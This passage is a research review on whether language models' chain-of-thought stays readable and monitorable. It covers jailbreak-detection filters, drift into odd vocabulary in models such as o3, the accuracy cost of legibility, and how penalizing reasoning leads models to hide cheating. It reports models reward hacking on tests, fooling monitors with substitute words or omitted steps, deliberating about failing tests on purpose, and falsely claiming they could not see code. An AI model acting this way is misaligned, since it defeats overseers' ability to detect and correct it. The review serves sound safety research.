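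On simple arithmetic problems the figures were 54%, 88% and 27%. Keywords are often enough to answer a factual question, but an arithmetic problem also depends on how the words relate. The models seem to have recovered some of these relationships, though they lost much more than on the factual questions. Text that a person cannot read may therefore be fairly legible to a model.

### Defenses in 2026

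Perplexity filters are still in use, usually alongside other checks. *SCI-Defense* (2026) describes a system to protect language models from manipulation when they rank search results. One model in the system looks for manipulative persuasion. Gibberish strings contain none, so the system also checks the perplexity of 10-token windows to catch them.

Newer detectors look for a change partway through a prompt. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, measure entropy, which is how uncertain a model is about the next token. They compare the entropy at each token with its normal level in the developer's fixed instructions and keep a running total:

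W(t) = max(0, W(t−1) + Z(t))

Here Z(t) is how far the entropy at token t is above the normal level, and is negative when the entropy is below that level. One surprising word hardly affects the total, but a long uncertain stretch raises the total until it sets off an alarm.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested detectors on 1,012 attacks from five methods and 1,012 harmless prompts, chosen to have perplexities similar to those of the fluent attacks. A detector's score is how often it ranks a random attack above a random harmless prompt, so guessing would score 0.5. Across six open models, whole-prompt perplexity scored between 0.46 and 0.51, the best window filter for each model between 0.77 and 0.91, and the running total between 0.82 and 0.91. The running total seems to matter more than entropy, since a version that added up each token's surprise did better on the one model where they compared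 the two.

Many attacks that look fluent on average therefore still leave a detectable trace. But the tests used older models, and every attack added a string to the end of a request. Alshaalan and Rodrigues warn that attackers may search for strings that don't change the entropy. They recommend combining the detector with a guard model, a separate language model that checks whether a prompt is harmful. The guard can then check only the prompts that the detector flags, although any attack the detector misses would also bypass the guard.

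Perplexity filters may miss jailbreaks that rely on ordinary meaning. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) ran one on 3,000 fluent prompts at five different thresholds. The filter flagged none of them at any threshold, although 346 were successful jailbreaks. The paper attributes this to using the filter against attacks it was not designed to catch, since its inventors had already warned that it misses prompts written by people.

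## Does reasoning become unreadable when only answers are rewarded?

A reward for right answers doesn't depend on how a model words its reasoning, so the wording can drift when a model is trained on that reward alone. Researchers disagree about how often it becomes unreadable. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 reasoning model, developed an odd vocabulary during such training. But the best-known evidence of gibberish from an open model, DeepSeek-R1, seems to have come mostly from a faulty server.

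### What the reward leaves open

Under the reward that Sullivan and Koller assume in their proofs, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a model's expected reward on a problem is

Σ P(reasoning) × P(right answer | reasoning)

where the sum covers every chain of thought the model might write. If a plain sentence and a garbled one lead the model to the right answer equally often, they earn the same reward.

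Chance can also strengthen habits that do nothing. In a common training method called GRPO, the model makes a group of attempts at a problem, and training makes each attempt more or less likely depending on how its reward compares with the group's average. If 16 of 64 attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt counts for +0.75 and each wrong one for −0.25. Imagine a useless habit, such as repeating a word, that appears in 4 of the right attempts and 12 of the wrong ones. Its total is

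4 × 0.75 − 12 × 0.25 = 0

and training leaves it alone. If it happens to appear in 5 right attempts and 10 wrong ones, the total is 1.25, and training makes the habit more common.

1a3orn's *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (2025) calls these habits spandrels, a biologist's term for by-products of evolution. Meta's researchers saw something similar when they trained a coding model. According to a passage from their report, quoted in the discussion of 1a3orn's essay, gibberish usually lowers the reward and becomes rarer early in training, but it can increase later, when some of the attempts that contain it succeed.

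A model's early training on human text helps keep its reasoning readable, as does reinforcement learning's tendency to stay close to the original model. The model also has to be able to use its own reasoning, although that doesn't guarantee that anyone else can follow it.

### Five kinds of strange text

Some models switch languages in the middle of a sentence. Apollo Research, a safety lab, found that 0.55% of the reasoning tokens of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in context. Bilingual people switch languages too, and Sullivan and Koller are unsure how far the models' switching counts as language drift.

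Models also use shorthand. DeepSeek V3.2, whose training penalized long reasoning, tends to drop verbs and spaces as its reasoning goes on. In one logic puzzle it shortened the names of animals, writing "Dg" for "Dog". These abbreviations lengthened one passage from 89 tokens to 92, so the model was probably imitating human note-taking rather than developing an efficient code.

A word can also take on a new meaning while the sentence still reads normally. This is harder to notice than gibberish, and a reader who takes the word in its usual sense may misunderstand the reasoning.

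In other cases, a model repeats words that seem meaningless. The finished version of o3 sometimes wrote long strings of "disclaim", "illusions" and "overshadow" before returning to the problem.

Finally, a company that hosts an open model can set it up incorrectly. The model may then produce what the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist calls "token soup", text that looks almost like randomly chosen tokens. Token soup can appear in the final answer as well as the reasoning. Because it results from how the company runs the model, it isn't evidence about the effects of training.

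### Gibberish that depended on the server

Jose (2025) examined 14 models in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*. R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters into their reasoning, then wrote coherent answers. Claude models' reasoning was easier to read. Among models trained in the same way, larger ones tended to write less readable reasoning, and harder questions made the problem worse.

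Jose also tested whether the unreadable text was useful by cutting off QwQ's reasoning where it became hard to read. Accuracy fell by 53%. Accuracy evidently depended on something in the removed text, but that text included any readable reasoning that came later. Jose acknowledged in the discussion of 1a3orn's essay that removing text a model would normally write may itself disrupt the model.

The R1 results surprised nostalgebraist, who had used R1 heavily and usually found its reasoning fluent. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist reran Jose's code on the same 100 graduate-level science questions, with three attempts at each, but had the company Novita run the model instead of Targon, the company Jose had used. Both companies seem to have run R1 compressed to the same 8-bit precision. In both cases, GPT-4o scored the reasoning for illegibility, giving higher scores to less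 readable text.

| Result | Targon (Jose) | Novita (re-run) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Reasoning that scored 7 or higher | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The accuracy figures help show which setup was faulty. If R1 had needed the gibberish to solve hard problems, Novita's more readable version should have done worse than Targon's. But on the questions where Targon's reasoning was least readable, Targon's answers were wrong 78% of the time and Novita's 48%.

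*What counts as illegible reasoning?* describes another attempt to reproduce the R1 result, which also found no garbled text. The least readable example was a long, repetitive, but understandable solution to a chemistry problem. The post also criticizes using a language model as the judge. GPT-4o gave consistent scores when it judged the same text again, but other judges disagreed with its scores. GPT-4o also gave worse scores to reasoning that switched languages coherently or showed that the model was confused, although a monitor could follow both.

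Jose found the re-run convincing and conceded that faulty setups had contaminated the results, so the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. Jose had relied on the companies' labels and regretted not testing which companies ran R1 properly. Jose still thinks the experiments on whether models use unreadable reasoning are interesting. Jose also thinks, without much confidence, that the QwQ results may depend less on the server.

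Jose also points out that unreadable reasoning could help a model, but less than readable reasoning does. The re-run doesn't rule this out, and nostalgebraist agrees. In another of Jose's experiments, with 100 attempts at each of 100 questions, readability correlated very little with accuracy overall. The more readable attempts did better on some questions and worse on others.

A later experiment gave QwQ complete chains of thought and measured how often it answered correctly. The less readable ones led to more right answers, but the effect disappeared after the experimenter controlled for length. Length could explain the effect because a longer chain of thought may contain both more useful work and more confusing text.

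### Three small models learn arithmetic

Sullivan and Koller avoided the server problem by training models themselves. They used three small models that had learned only to predict text: Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. They trained each on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, in two ways: reinforcement learning with a reward for the right answer, and supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions. They ran each combination of model and method with five random seeds, for a total of 30 runs.

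To measure readability, the researchers gave three other small models part of each chain of thought, without the question, and asked them to guess the answer it was leading to. The excerpts ranged from none of the text to the first 90%. A guess counted if it matched the trained model's answer, whether or not that answer was right. The test builds on *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026).

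The last two columns of the table show how much easier the reinforcement-learning text was to follow than the fine-tuning text. A negative number means the reinforcement-learning text was harder to follow. Because one training method often produced a more accurate model than the other, Sullivan and Koller also compared versions with similar accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy before training | After reinforcement learning | After fine-tuning | Readability difference, best versions | Readability difference, similar accuracy |
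|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| Gemma | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Qwen | 61% | 79% | 63% | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Reinforcement learning made the reasoning of Llama and Gemma harder to follow than fine-tuning did, but it made almost no difference for Qwen. Sullivan and Koller think this is because Qwen could already do the task. Before training, it often gave the right answer, then invented another question and answered that too, so the last answer in its text was wrong. (The table counts either answer.) About two thirds of Qwen's improvement came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma had to learn to solve the problems, and their wording may have changed as they learned.

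They also tested how well the other four runs of the same model and training method could interpret each run's reasoning. For Llama and Gemma, the runs trained by reinforcement learning were worse at interpreting one another's reasoning than the fine-tuned runs were, which suggests that each run had drifted in its own direction. Qwen showed the opposite pattern. If larger models behave like Llama and Gemma, a company cannot assume that another run of the same model will make a good monitor.

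The drift was mild. In one problem, a dog groomer charges $100 and offers a 30% discount. After reinforcement learning, Llama's reasoning referred to the $100 as "the total cost of the dog" but still reached the correct grooming price of $70. A person can easily follow this reasoning. Sullivan and Koller treat the wording as a change in what the words refer to, but it could also be an ordinary mistake by a very small model.

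The evidence for the explanation based on new tasks comes from only three models and one set of problems, and Qwen differs from the other two in more than its starting accuracy. The fine-tuned models also had worked solutions to imitate. The readers may have found that style familiar, which would make the reinforcement-learning text look worse by comparison even if it had hardly changed. Sullivan and Koller plan to add more datasets and acknowledge that none of the reasoning in the experiment was as illegible as that of some frontier models.

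### How o3's vocabulary changed

The best evidence of shifting word meanings in a large model comes from OpenAI, where Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya (2026) studied versions of o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They examined its reasoning about being graded or watched. Early in reinforcement learning, the model rarely used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator". Later it used them more often, and increasingly to refer to whoever or whatever might be checking its work from outside the scenario. The researchers needed extensive manual review to spot these terms, because they stand out less than "disclaim" and "illusions".

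METR, which evaluates AI systems, noticed something similar in GPT-5. The model seemed to use "Redwood" for nearly anything to do with AI safety or evaluation, though Redwood Research is one safety organization. In the five test scenarios that Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied, o3 used "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI".

In the discussion of the study *Metagaming matters for training evaluation and oversight*, Schoen gave a sample of the model's reasoning from before safety training. In it, the model is working out whether it is supposed to fail a test on purpose. A reader can follow much of the argument, but the phrase "overshadow parted illusions" interrupts it. Schoen says that the reasoning in such transcripts often fits several incompatible explanations of the model's actions. A monitor could therefore understand most of the words and still not learn why the model acted as it did.

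The early versions contained the odd words but not the extreme repetition. Schoen had blamed reinforcement learning for the repetition, but after seeing these versions concluded that safety training was largely responsible. In that training, OpenAI fine-tuned the model on examples that included reasoning, which trained the chain of thought directly. The comparison shows that the repetition increased during safety training, but not what caused the increase. It also shows that a model's reasoning can become less readable while it is being trained toward approved examples, which neither Schoen nor nostalgebraist had expected.

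### What the odd words might be for

The essay by 1a3orn lists six possible causes of strange reasoning text, which may act together, and suggests how to tell them apart.

| Possible cause | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| A more efficient language | Removing the odd words greatly reduces accuracy |
| Useless by-products of training | Removing them has little or no effect |
| A way to escape a repetitive line of thought | They come in long blocks, and removing them reduces accuracy somewhat |
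| Deliberate concealment | They are more common when someone is likely to check the reasoning |
| Random drift | Penalizing them does not reduce accuracy |
| Conflict between learned habits | They appear mainly on unusual kinds of questions |

There is some evidence against concealment. Compared with ordinary text, the word "marinade" was 8,344 times as common in o3's reasoning about science questions and 6,943 times as common in its reasoning during alignment tests. A model using the word to hide its intentions should have used it more in the alignment tests. Random drift is probably not the whole explanation either, since DeepSeek's reward for using one language slightly reduced R1's performance.

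An informal test suggests that o3 treats some of the odd words in its reasoning as filler. When a user scattered these words through a prompt, o3 ignored them and did the task, whereas other random words affected its output, which also mentioned the nonsense. But a model may treat words in a prompt differently from words in its own reasoning, so the test doesn't show that the odd words are useless in o3's reasoning.

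A more efficient language may also be hard to find. *Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty* describes an attempt to train a small model to solve math problems with reasoning that didn't look like understandable math. Training sometimes produced text that fooled the monitor. With a stronger monitor, it did not produce reasoning that was both unreadable and helpful, even after about 4,000 steps and a billion tokens. The experiment tested for a large change in a small model, so it is weaker evidence about whether the meanings of a few words would shift gradually during much longer training.

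### Is drift the default?

Schoen argues that training on answers alone will shift the meanings of words in a model's reasoning unless developers prevent it. Schoen expects the result to resemble private notes whose shorthand has changed over the years until nobody else can read them, rather than a completely new language. The evidence includes o3's reasoning, the foreign words in GPT-5.3-Codex, the gibberish in Meta's coding model, and the poor readability that DeepSeek reported in R1-Zero. On this view, a model that reasons in tidy, friendly English has probably had some training on its reasoning, whether or not its developer intended it.

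Both nostalgebraist and 1a3orn think the strangest text comes from accidents of particular training runs. According to nostalgebraist, no other company's models reason as strangely as o3, even though several are more capable and probably had more reinforcement learning. If that training naturally made reasoning illegible, some of those models should have become illegible too. 1a3orn adds that later OpenAI models may have learned from o3's reasoning, so their odd words would not be independent evidence. 1a3orn also considers "watchers" the kind of jargon that people invent all the time.

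Anthropic's models fit either account. Anthropic trained directly on the reasoning of its earlier models and intended to stop with Claude 4.5, but the newer models still started by learning from the older models' reasoning. Anthropic also mistakenly exposed some of the newer models' reasoning to the systems that graded them. Schoen thinks this is probably why Claude's reasoning is so readable. The readability could also mean that a model that starts with readable reasoning keeps it, even through long training on answers alone.

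The main objection to Schoen's view, from nostalgebraist, is that it may be impossible to refute. If unreadable reasoning supports the view, and readable reasoning only shows that the developer trained for readability, no observation of a finished model can count against the view. Schoen replies that the objectors have the same problem, because they explain each new oddity as another training mistake. Both criticisms seem fair, since companies disclose too little about their training for outsiders to check either explanation.

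The two sides disagree less than this suggests. They agree that the loops of repeated words are probably useless, and nostalgebraist claims only that readability depends on details of the training, not that models stay readable by default. Schoen thinks developers could probably fix the problem with little effort, but doubts they will be disciplined enough to do it, and doesn't know whether the fixes would make the reasoning less faithful.

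A controlled experiment could decide between them. A developer would start several copies of a large model from different sets of readable reasoning, reward only their answers, and keep the reasoning hidden from graders and out of later training. People who had not followed the training would then try to explain the words used in the reasoning of versions saved along the way. If meanings shifted in nearly every copy, and kept shifting further as training went on, Schoen would be right about the default. If most copies stayed readable through as much training as o3 had, or if the result depended mainly on the starting examples, what happened in o3 would look like an accident.

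## What does it cost to keep a model's reasoning readable?

In direct measurements, keeping a model's reasoning readable has reduced its accuracy by anywhere from almost nothing to more than half. The largest losses came when researchers trained a model to write a single text that both solved a problem and convinced a weaker checker. Using separate models for the two tasks removed nearly all of the loss, but the readable text then justified the answer without necessarily showing how the solving model had reached it.

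### DeepSeek's reward for keeping to one language

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, with rewards only for right answers and correct formatting. Its score on AIME, a math competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an extra reward that the company used for R1:

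language reward = words in the target language ÷ all words in the chain of thought

DeepSeek added this language reward to the other rewards. If a right answer earns 1 and the target language is English, a right answer with 60% English reasoning earns 1.6, while a wrong answer with purely English reasoning earns 1. The language reward therefore never lifts a wrong answer above a right one. But GRPO, the training method, compares attempts at the same problem. When all of them are right, only their language rewards differ, so training keeps pushing toward one language.

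DeepSeek tested the language reward by training a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. Language mixing gradually increased without the reward and stayed stable with it. Math performance was comparable with the reward, and coding performance was slightly worse.

Scores from successive stages of R1's training suggest a larger loss in performance, but they are a poor measure of it because DeepSeek changed much more than readability between stages. An early version, fine-tuned on thousands of readable, conversational examples, scored only 59.0% on AIME. DeepSeek attributes this drop to the small number of examples. Reinforcement learning with the language reward then raised the score to 74.0%, and the finished R1 reached 79.8%, slightly above R1-Zero. R1 remained behind R1-Zero on a Chinese math olympiad (78.8% against 88.1%) but did much better on a coding test (65.9% against 50.0%).

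The language reward also measures only part of legibility, since confused English scores as high as clear English. The loss in performance may also depend on which language the reader needs. Models usually reason in English unless told otherwise. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that forcing models to reason in another language often reduced accuracy, and that accuracy was lower in languages with little training data, such as Swahili and Yoruba.

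### Training a strong model to convince a weak checker

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) used a stricter test, counting a solution as legible only if a reader could tell whether it was correct. A smoothly written solution with a hidden mistake would fail.

A model from the GPT-4 family was first trained on grade-school math problems, with a reward only for right answers. Its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and later became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right. Human contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution. They could reliably judge solutions from before this training, but they became slower and less accurate as the training went on, especially on problems the model often got wrong.

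A prover-verifier game trains a large model, the prover, alongside a much smaller one, the verifier, which learns to predict whether a solution is correct. The prover is trained to write solutions that the verifier accepts, correct ones in its "helpful" role and incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. After each round, the researchers train a new verifier on a mixture that includes the latest solutions, then train the prover against it. The sneaky solutions should teach the verifier to look for mistakes instead of relying on a convincing style.

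The reward depends on v, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for a batch of solutions to the same problem in the same role:

- v, if v is above zero and the solution fits the role
- −v, if v is above zero and the solution does not fit the role
- −1, if v is zero or less

A correct solution in the helpful role therefore gets −1, the same as an incorrect one, if the verifier rates it less convincing than average. This strong pressure toward legibility may explain some of the lost accuracy. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but the verifier did not become steadily harder to fool. They suspect that the two roles developed different styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without checking the math.

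Over several rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate, and contractors could judge its solutions about as well as those from before training. It remained less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports 60% accuracy for the helpful prover and 80% for the other model.

The verifier's size also mattered. Training worked when the verifier had between about 1/1,000 and 1/60 of the prover's computing power. With 1/10,000, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to check. With a verifier as large as the prover, the prover was accurate but its solutions were again hard to check, so a text that satisfies a strong reader may not help a weak one.

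The game also trains the model to deceive skillfully, because the same model plays both the helpful and sneaky roles and only its instructions differ. As training went on, the sneaky solutions had fewer and subtler mistakes, and contractors got worse at spotting them, although Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part of the human study had design flaws. A reader who doesn't know which role the model was playing cannot treat a solution's clarity as evidence that it is right.

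The gap of 20 percentage points may overstate how much accuracy is lost by keeping a model's reasoning readable. Kirchner and colleagues note that they could have stopped training for correctness earlier, when the model was less accurate but easier to read. They also required the same text to serve as both working and explanation. They suggest letting one model reason without having to be readable and training another to turn its work into a clear proof.

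### Separating the solver from the explainer

Kim and Lee tested this proposal with Llama 2 7B, an open model from 2023. They trained a solver to give correct answers, then froze it. They trained a second model, the translator, to rewrite the solver's solutions so that a smaller verifier could check them, without changing the answers. In its sneaky role, the translator received the correct answer and tried to make the verifier accept a different one.

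| Model | Accuracy on grade-school math |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the separation reduced accuracy by almost nothing, though writing a second text takes extra computation. The ordinary game reduced accuracy by nearly 35 percentage points. Kim and Lee suggest that part of this loss may have come from making the prover write its proof without reasoning first. They did no tests with human readers, and their evidence of better legibility is that the translations generally became shorter and more structured.

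Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it keeps the solver's answer. This is much weaker than faithfulness to the solver's reasoning, which their reward does not measure. The translator might justify a right answer by a method the solver never used, like Kulveit's expert who reaches a conclusion one way and defends it another. That hardly matters to someone checking a math answer, since a proof can be valid even if the solver didn't use it. But someone looking for signs of cheating would still need to read the solver's own text.

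Bhambri and colleagues also recommend training models on raw reasoning and writing separate explanations for users, because R1's raw reasoning was the best training material for most of their small models but the hardest to read. Readers rated its mental demand at 4.65 out of 5, compared with 2.31 for the correct derivations generated by an algorithm. Bhambri and colleagues' companion paper, *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), reports nearly identical ratings and may not be independent evidence.

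Using the same text to reach an answer and explain it does not always lower accuracy. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) describes REMUL, a method that trains a model's reasoning using several other models, called listeners. REMUL improved both accuracy and a measure of faithfulness, but these gains disappeared with only one listener. An AI rater using Emmons and colleagues' criteria gave REMUL's reasoning an average legibility score of 94.1, apparently out of 100. Training for correct answers alone lowered legibility by 2.1 points, a much smaller loss than in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, where solutions became unintelligible.

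### Can weaker models use the reasoning?

Small, cheap models can monitor large ones only if they can follow the large models' reasoning. Roytburg and colleagues tested this with 84,396 chains of thought from 12 open models, on problems from competition math, graduate-level science and law-school admission tests.

The researchers took only chains of thought that had led to the right answer, gave two small models longer and longer opening portions of each, and checked whether the small models could finish the problem. A model's transfer utility is the small models' average accuracy over all the cutoff points. If they were right 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the time at four cutoffs, the transfer utility would be 50%.

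Another measure, called evenness here, is higher when the small models first reach the right answer at many different points rather than mostly at the same few. A chain of thought that reveals the answer in a single step would score low. The table gives ranks for half of the models, where 1 is best and 12 is worst.

| Model | Accuracy | Shortness | Lack of repetition | Transfer utility | Evenness |
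|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 4 | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 70% | 10 | 11 | 1 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 11 | 8 | 3 | 10 |
| Magistral Small | 62% | 2 | 4 | 12 | 3 |
| OpenReasoning 32B | 58% | 12 | 7 | 2 | 12 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 49% | 1 | 3 | 7 | 2 |

Shortness conflicts with transfer utility, or how much a model's reasoning helps other models. Gemma 3 12B used 686 tokens on average and OpenReasoning used 5,716, yet small models got more help from OpenReasoning. A concise text may skip steps that a weaker reader needs, while a long one includes them along with repetition and changes of direction. Transfer utility is also negatively correlated with evenness (−0.50).

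The first tenth of a long text contains more material than the first tenth of a short one, which could favor wordy models. Roytburg and colleagues adjusted for length and got a fairly similar ranking, with a correlation of 0.73 with the original. Length therefore explains some of the differences in transfer utility, but probably not all.

More accurate models tended to have lower transfer utility, but the correlation was only −0.35, and Kimi K2 and R1 did well on both. The 12 models also differ in size, training data and other ways, so the study cannot show how much accuracy a developer would lose by making a given model's reasoning easier to follow.

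Transfer utility did predict how well small models could check math solutions. When the researchers inserted mistakes into the reasoning, transfer utility had a correlation of 0.90 with the share of a small monitor's alarms that were correct. Monitors also did better on Kimi K2's natural mistakes, with an F1 score of 0.80, than on GPT-OSS-120B's, with a score of 0.47. F1 combines the share of mistakes caught with the share of alarms that were correct. On the science questions, transfer utility did not help predict how well monitors did once the researchers controlled for length, probably because the small models didn't know enough science to check the facts.

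### Paying with computing power

A developer can also pay for monitorability with extra computation. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measured this with a score called g-mean², the square of the geometric mean of two rates:

g-mean² = share of bad cases flagged × share of harmless cases cleared

Suppose a model cheats in 10 of 1,000 attempts, and a monitor's score is the share of cheating attempts it catches times the share of honest attempts it clears. A monitor that catches 8 of the 10 and clears 891 of the 990 honest attempts scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that never flags an attempt is right 99% of the time but scores 0 × 1 = 0. One that flags attempts by tossing a coin scores about 0.25.

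OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasoned for longer could generally match the capability of a larger one that reasoned briefly, and that the smaller model was easier to monitor at that equal capability. It tested a series of models whose pretraining compute varied about a hundredfold, giving them all reinforcement learning on the same tasks and running each at several levels of reasoning effort. OpenAI had expected something like this because a larger model does more computation for each token and so can do more of its thinking outside the text.

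Computation per token is roughly proportional to a model's size, so a model one fifth as large that writes ten times as many tokens uses about twice as much computation. These numbers are illustrative, and the actual tradeoff depends on the models and the task. OpenAI calls this extra computation a monitorability tax. Spending the same extra computation on longer reasoning by the larger model would make it slightly more capable but less monitorable than the smaller one.

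Replacing a larger model with a smaller one may not be possible on the hardest tasks, because the smaller model may be unable to match a larger one that is already reasoning at full effort. Users may also have to wait longer, which OpenAI did not take into account. OpenAI trained each model only once, and one medium-sized model did not fit the trend. It also measured capability on math, science and coding, which were similar to the training tasks.

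Asking the model follow-up questions may take less compute than having it reason longer every time, because a developer could ask them only about suspicious cases. After the model had answered, OpenAI asked it a question such as whether it had used a hint, and gave the monitor the model's reasoning about that question. This improved monitorability, especially when the original reasoning was short. Giving the monitor only the model's reply helped less. However, OpenAI tried only a few kinds of question.

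### How large is the cost?

Legibility seems to reduce accuracy only slightly when a developer asks only for one language or lets a separate model write the explanation. The loss can be large when the solver's own text has to convince a weaker reader, but its size is uncertain. Similar games lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points in one study and nearly 35 in another. Most of these figures come from grade-school math and old models, so they are weak evidence about frontier models on hard problems.

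The studies also measure different things. A clear English solution with one subtle mistake would get full marks from DeepSeek's language reward and might score well with an AI rater, but it would fail Kirchner and colleagues' test if readers missed the mistake. A short, correct proof might pass that test but give too little help for a small model to finish the problem. Comparing a two-point drop on a rater's scale with a 20-point drop in accuracy, or converting either into extra computation, therefore requires deciding how much each is worth.

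A better comparison would apply all of these tests to the reasoning of several versions of one model, each trained under a different amount of legibility pressure. Roytburg and colleagues came closest. They applied six measures to the same texts, but the texts came from different models. No model ranked in the top three on all six measures.

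## When does training make readable reasoning hide behavior?

Readable reasoning can stop revealing a behavior when training rewards the behavior but penalizes the model for writing about it. This can also happen without a penalty on the reasoning, if rewarding outputs teaches the model something its reasoning never mentions. Newer training methods restore part of the lost information, but researchers have tested them mainly on models they had deliberately taught to misbehave.

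### A penalty for admitting to cheating

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that cheated on programming tasks by getting past the tests instead of solving the problems. The cheating was often explicit in the model's reasoning, so a second language model that read the reasoning, called a monitor, could catch it. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* later confirmed that monitoring a model's reasoning works better than monitoring only its actions in several practical settings.

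Baker and colleagues then reduced the model's reward when the monitor found cheating in its reasoning. As Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025) summarize the result in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, the incriminating reasoning disappeared but the cheating continued, and the monitor could no longer detect it. Baker and colleagues recommended against training a model's reasoning to look good.

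A smaller experiment shows how this can develop over time. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for passing two visible tests on each Python problem and used a hidden third test to check whether the code worked. They had first trained the model on a few examples of cheating so that it would try both cheating and solving the problems. When they also rewarded reasoning that looked honest to a monitor, cheating declined for about 400 training steps, then returned along with reasoning that fooled the monitor. A developer who checked only the early results would have thought the added reward worked.

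### Why the penalty misses the behavior

The penalty depends on the text, while the task reward still favors the behavior. Suppose cheating earns an average task reward of c and honest work earns h. The monitor catches a fraction d of the cheating, and each catch costs λ. Cheating then pays better than honest work whenever

c − d × λ > h

Suppose undetected cheating earns c = 1, honest work earns h = 0.3, and the penalty for detected cheating is λ = 1. If the monitor catches 80% of the cheating, cheating earns 0.2 on average and training favors honest work. If the model finds wording that lowers the detection rate to 10%, cheating earns 0.9 and training favors cheating. A larger penalty strengthens the pressure toward honest work, but it also increases the reward for avoiding detection.

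The result therefore depends on how hard the honest solution is and how easily the model can cheat without writing about it. Writing the expected answer to a visible test directly into a program takes almost no reasoning, so the model can leave the plan out. If the misbehavior needs many steps of reasoning, the model may have to disguise those steps to keep using them.

### Can models hide reasoning they need?

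Skaf and colleagues tested this with tasks that small models do much better with written reasoning. They used a simple program that looked for exact strings to penalize words the reasoning would normally contain. On multiplication problems and problems about a coin's final position after a series of flips, the model could still solve the problems, but it learned to use substitutes that the program did not recognize.

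In the coin task, the researchers tested whether the model relied on these substitutes by using the same first substitute in its reasoning every time, regardless of the correct value. Accuracy fell from 98% to about 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When they supplied the same opening without a substitute, accuracy stayed at 98%, so the substitutes carried information that the model needed.

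In a third task, the model answered questions about the beliefs and intentions of characters in stories, and the penalty applied to certain characters' names. The model also began to avoid names it had never seen in training. Skaf and colleagues worry that a penalty for something minor, such as swearing, could teach a model a habit of concealment that carries over to more serious matters, but they did not test whether it carries over that far.

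Their conditions made success relatively easy. The program could not detect meaning, and people could usually work out what the substitutes stood for. In the coin and multiplication tasks, the researchers introduced the penalties gradually and also penalized very short answers, so the model could not avoid the penalties by writing nothing. Even so, only one of the three final runs of the coin task succeeded within six hours.

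Small models have done worse when they had to change their whole way of reasoning. *Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty* describes an attempt to make a small model solve math problems in unreadable text. Even in the longest runs, its accuracy never came close to what very short readable reasoning achieved. The experiment allowed openly strange text, which the researcher considers easier to learn than reasoning hidden inside innocent text. One commenter thought the model was 10 to 1,000 times too small to succeed.

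Model size did matter in a related test by Anwar and colleagues, who rewarded models for solving simple equations while making a monitor expect a wrong answer. A 3-billion-parameter model learned to fool the monitor by leaving out steps, but its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 60%. A 7-billion-parameter model could fool the monitor almost every time and still earn a high task reward. When the researchers told the monitor to allow for missing steps, the larger model took much longer to fool it but eventually did so 90% of the time. Leaving out steps seems easier to learn than writing them in a hidden way, and it may become easier as models become able to do more reasoning without writing it down.

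### Penalties on the output alone

*Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note that led to a 2025 paper by Jacob Drori and colleagues, found that grading only the final output may not be enough to protect a model's reasoning. In one experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model had to work out which objects would set off a detector. The researchers penalized the word "detector" in its output, and in some runs the word also disappeared from the reasoning.

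In another experiment, the model could not solve a puzzle honestly because the researchers had replaced the stored answer with a wrong one. To succeed, the model had to read that answer from the checking program or alter the program. The researchers penalized output that a judge model interpreted as talking about reading the program. The judge never saw the reasoning or the commands, but the model also came to mention reading the program less often in its reasoning. In many attempts, it claimed it could not see the program's code while reading that code in the same turn.

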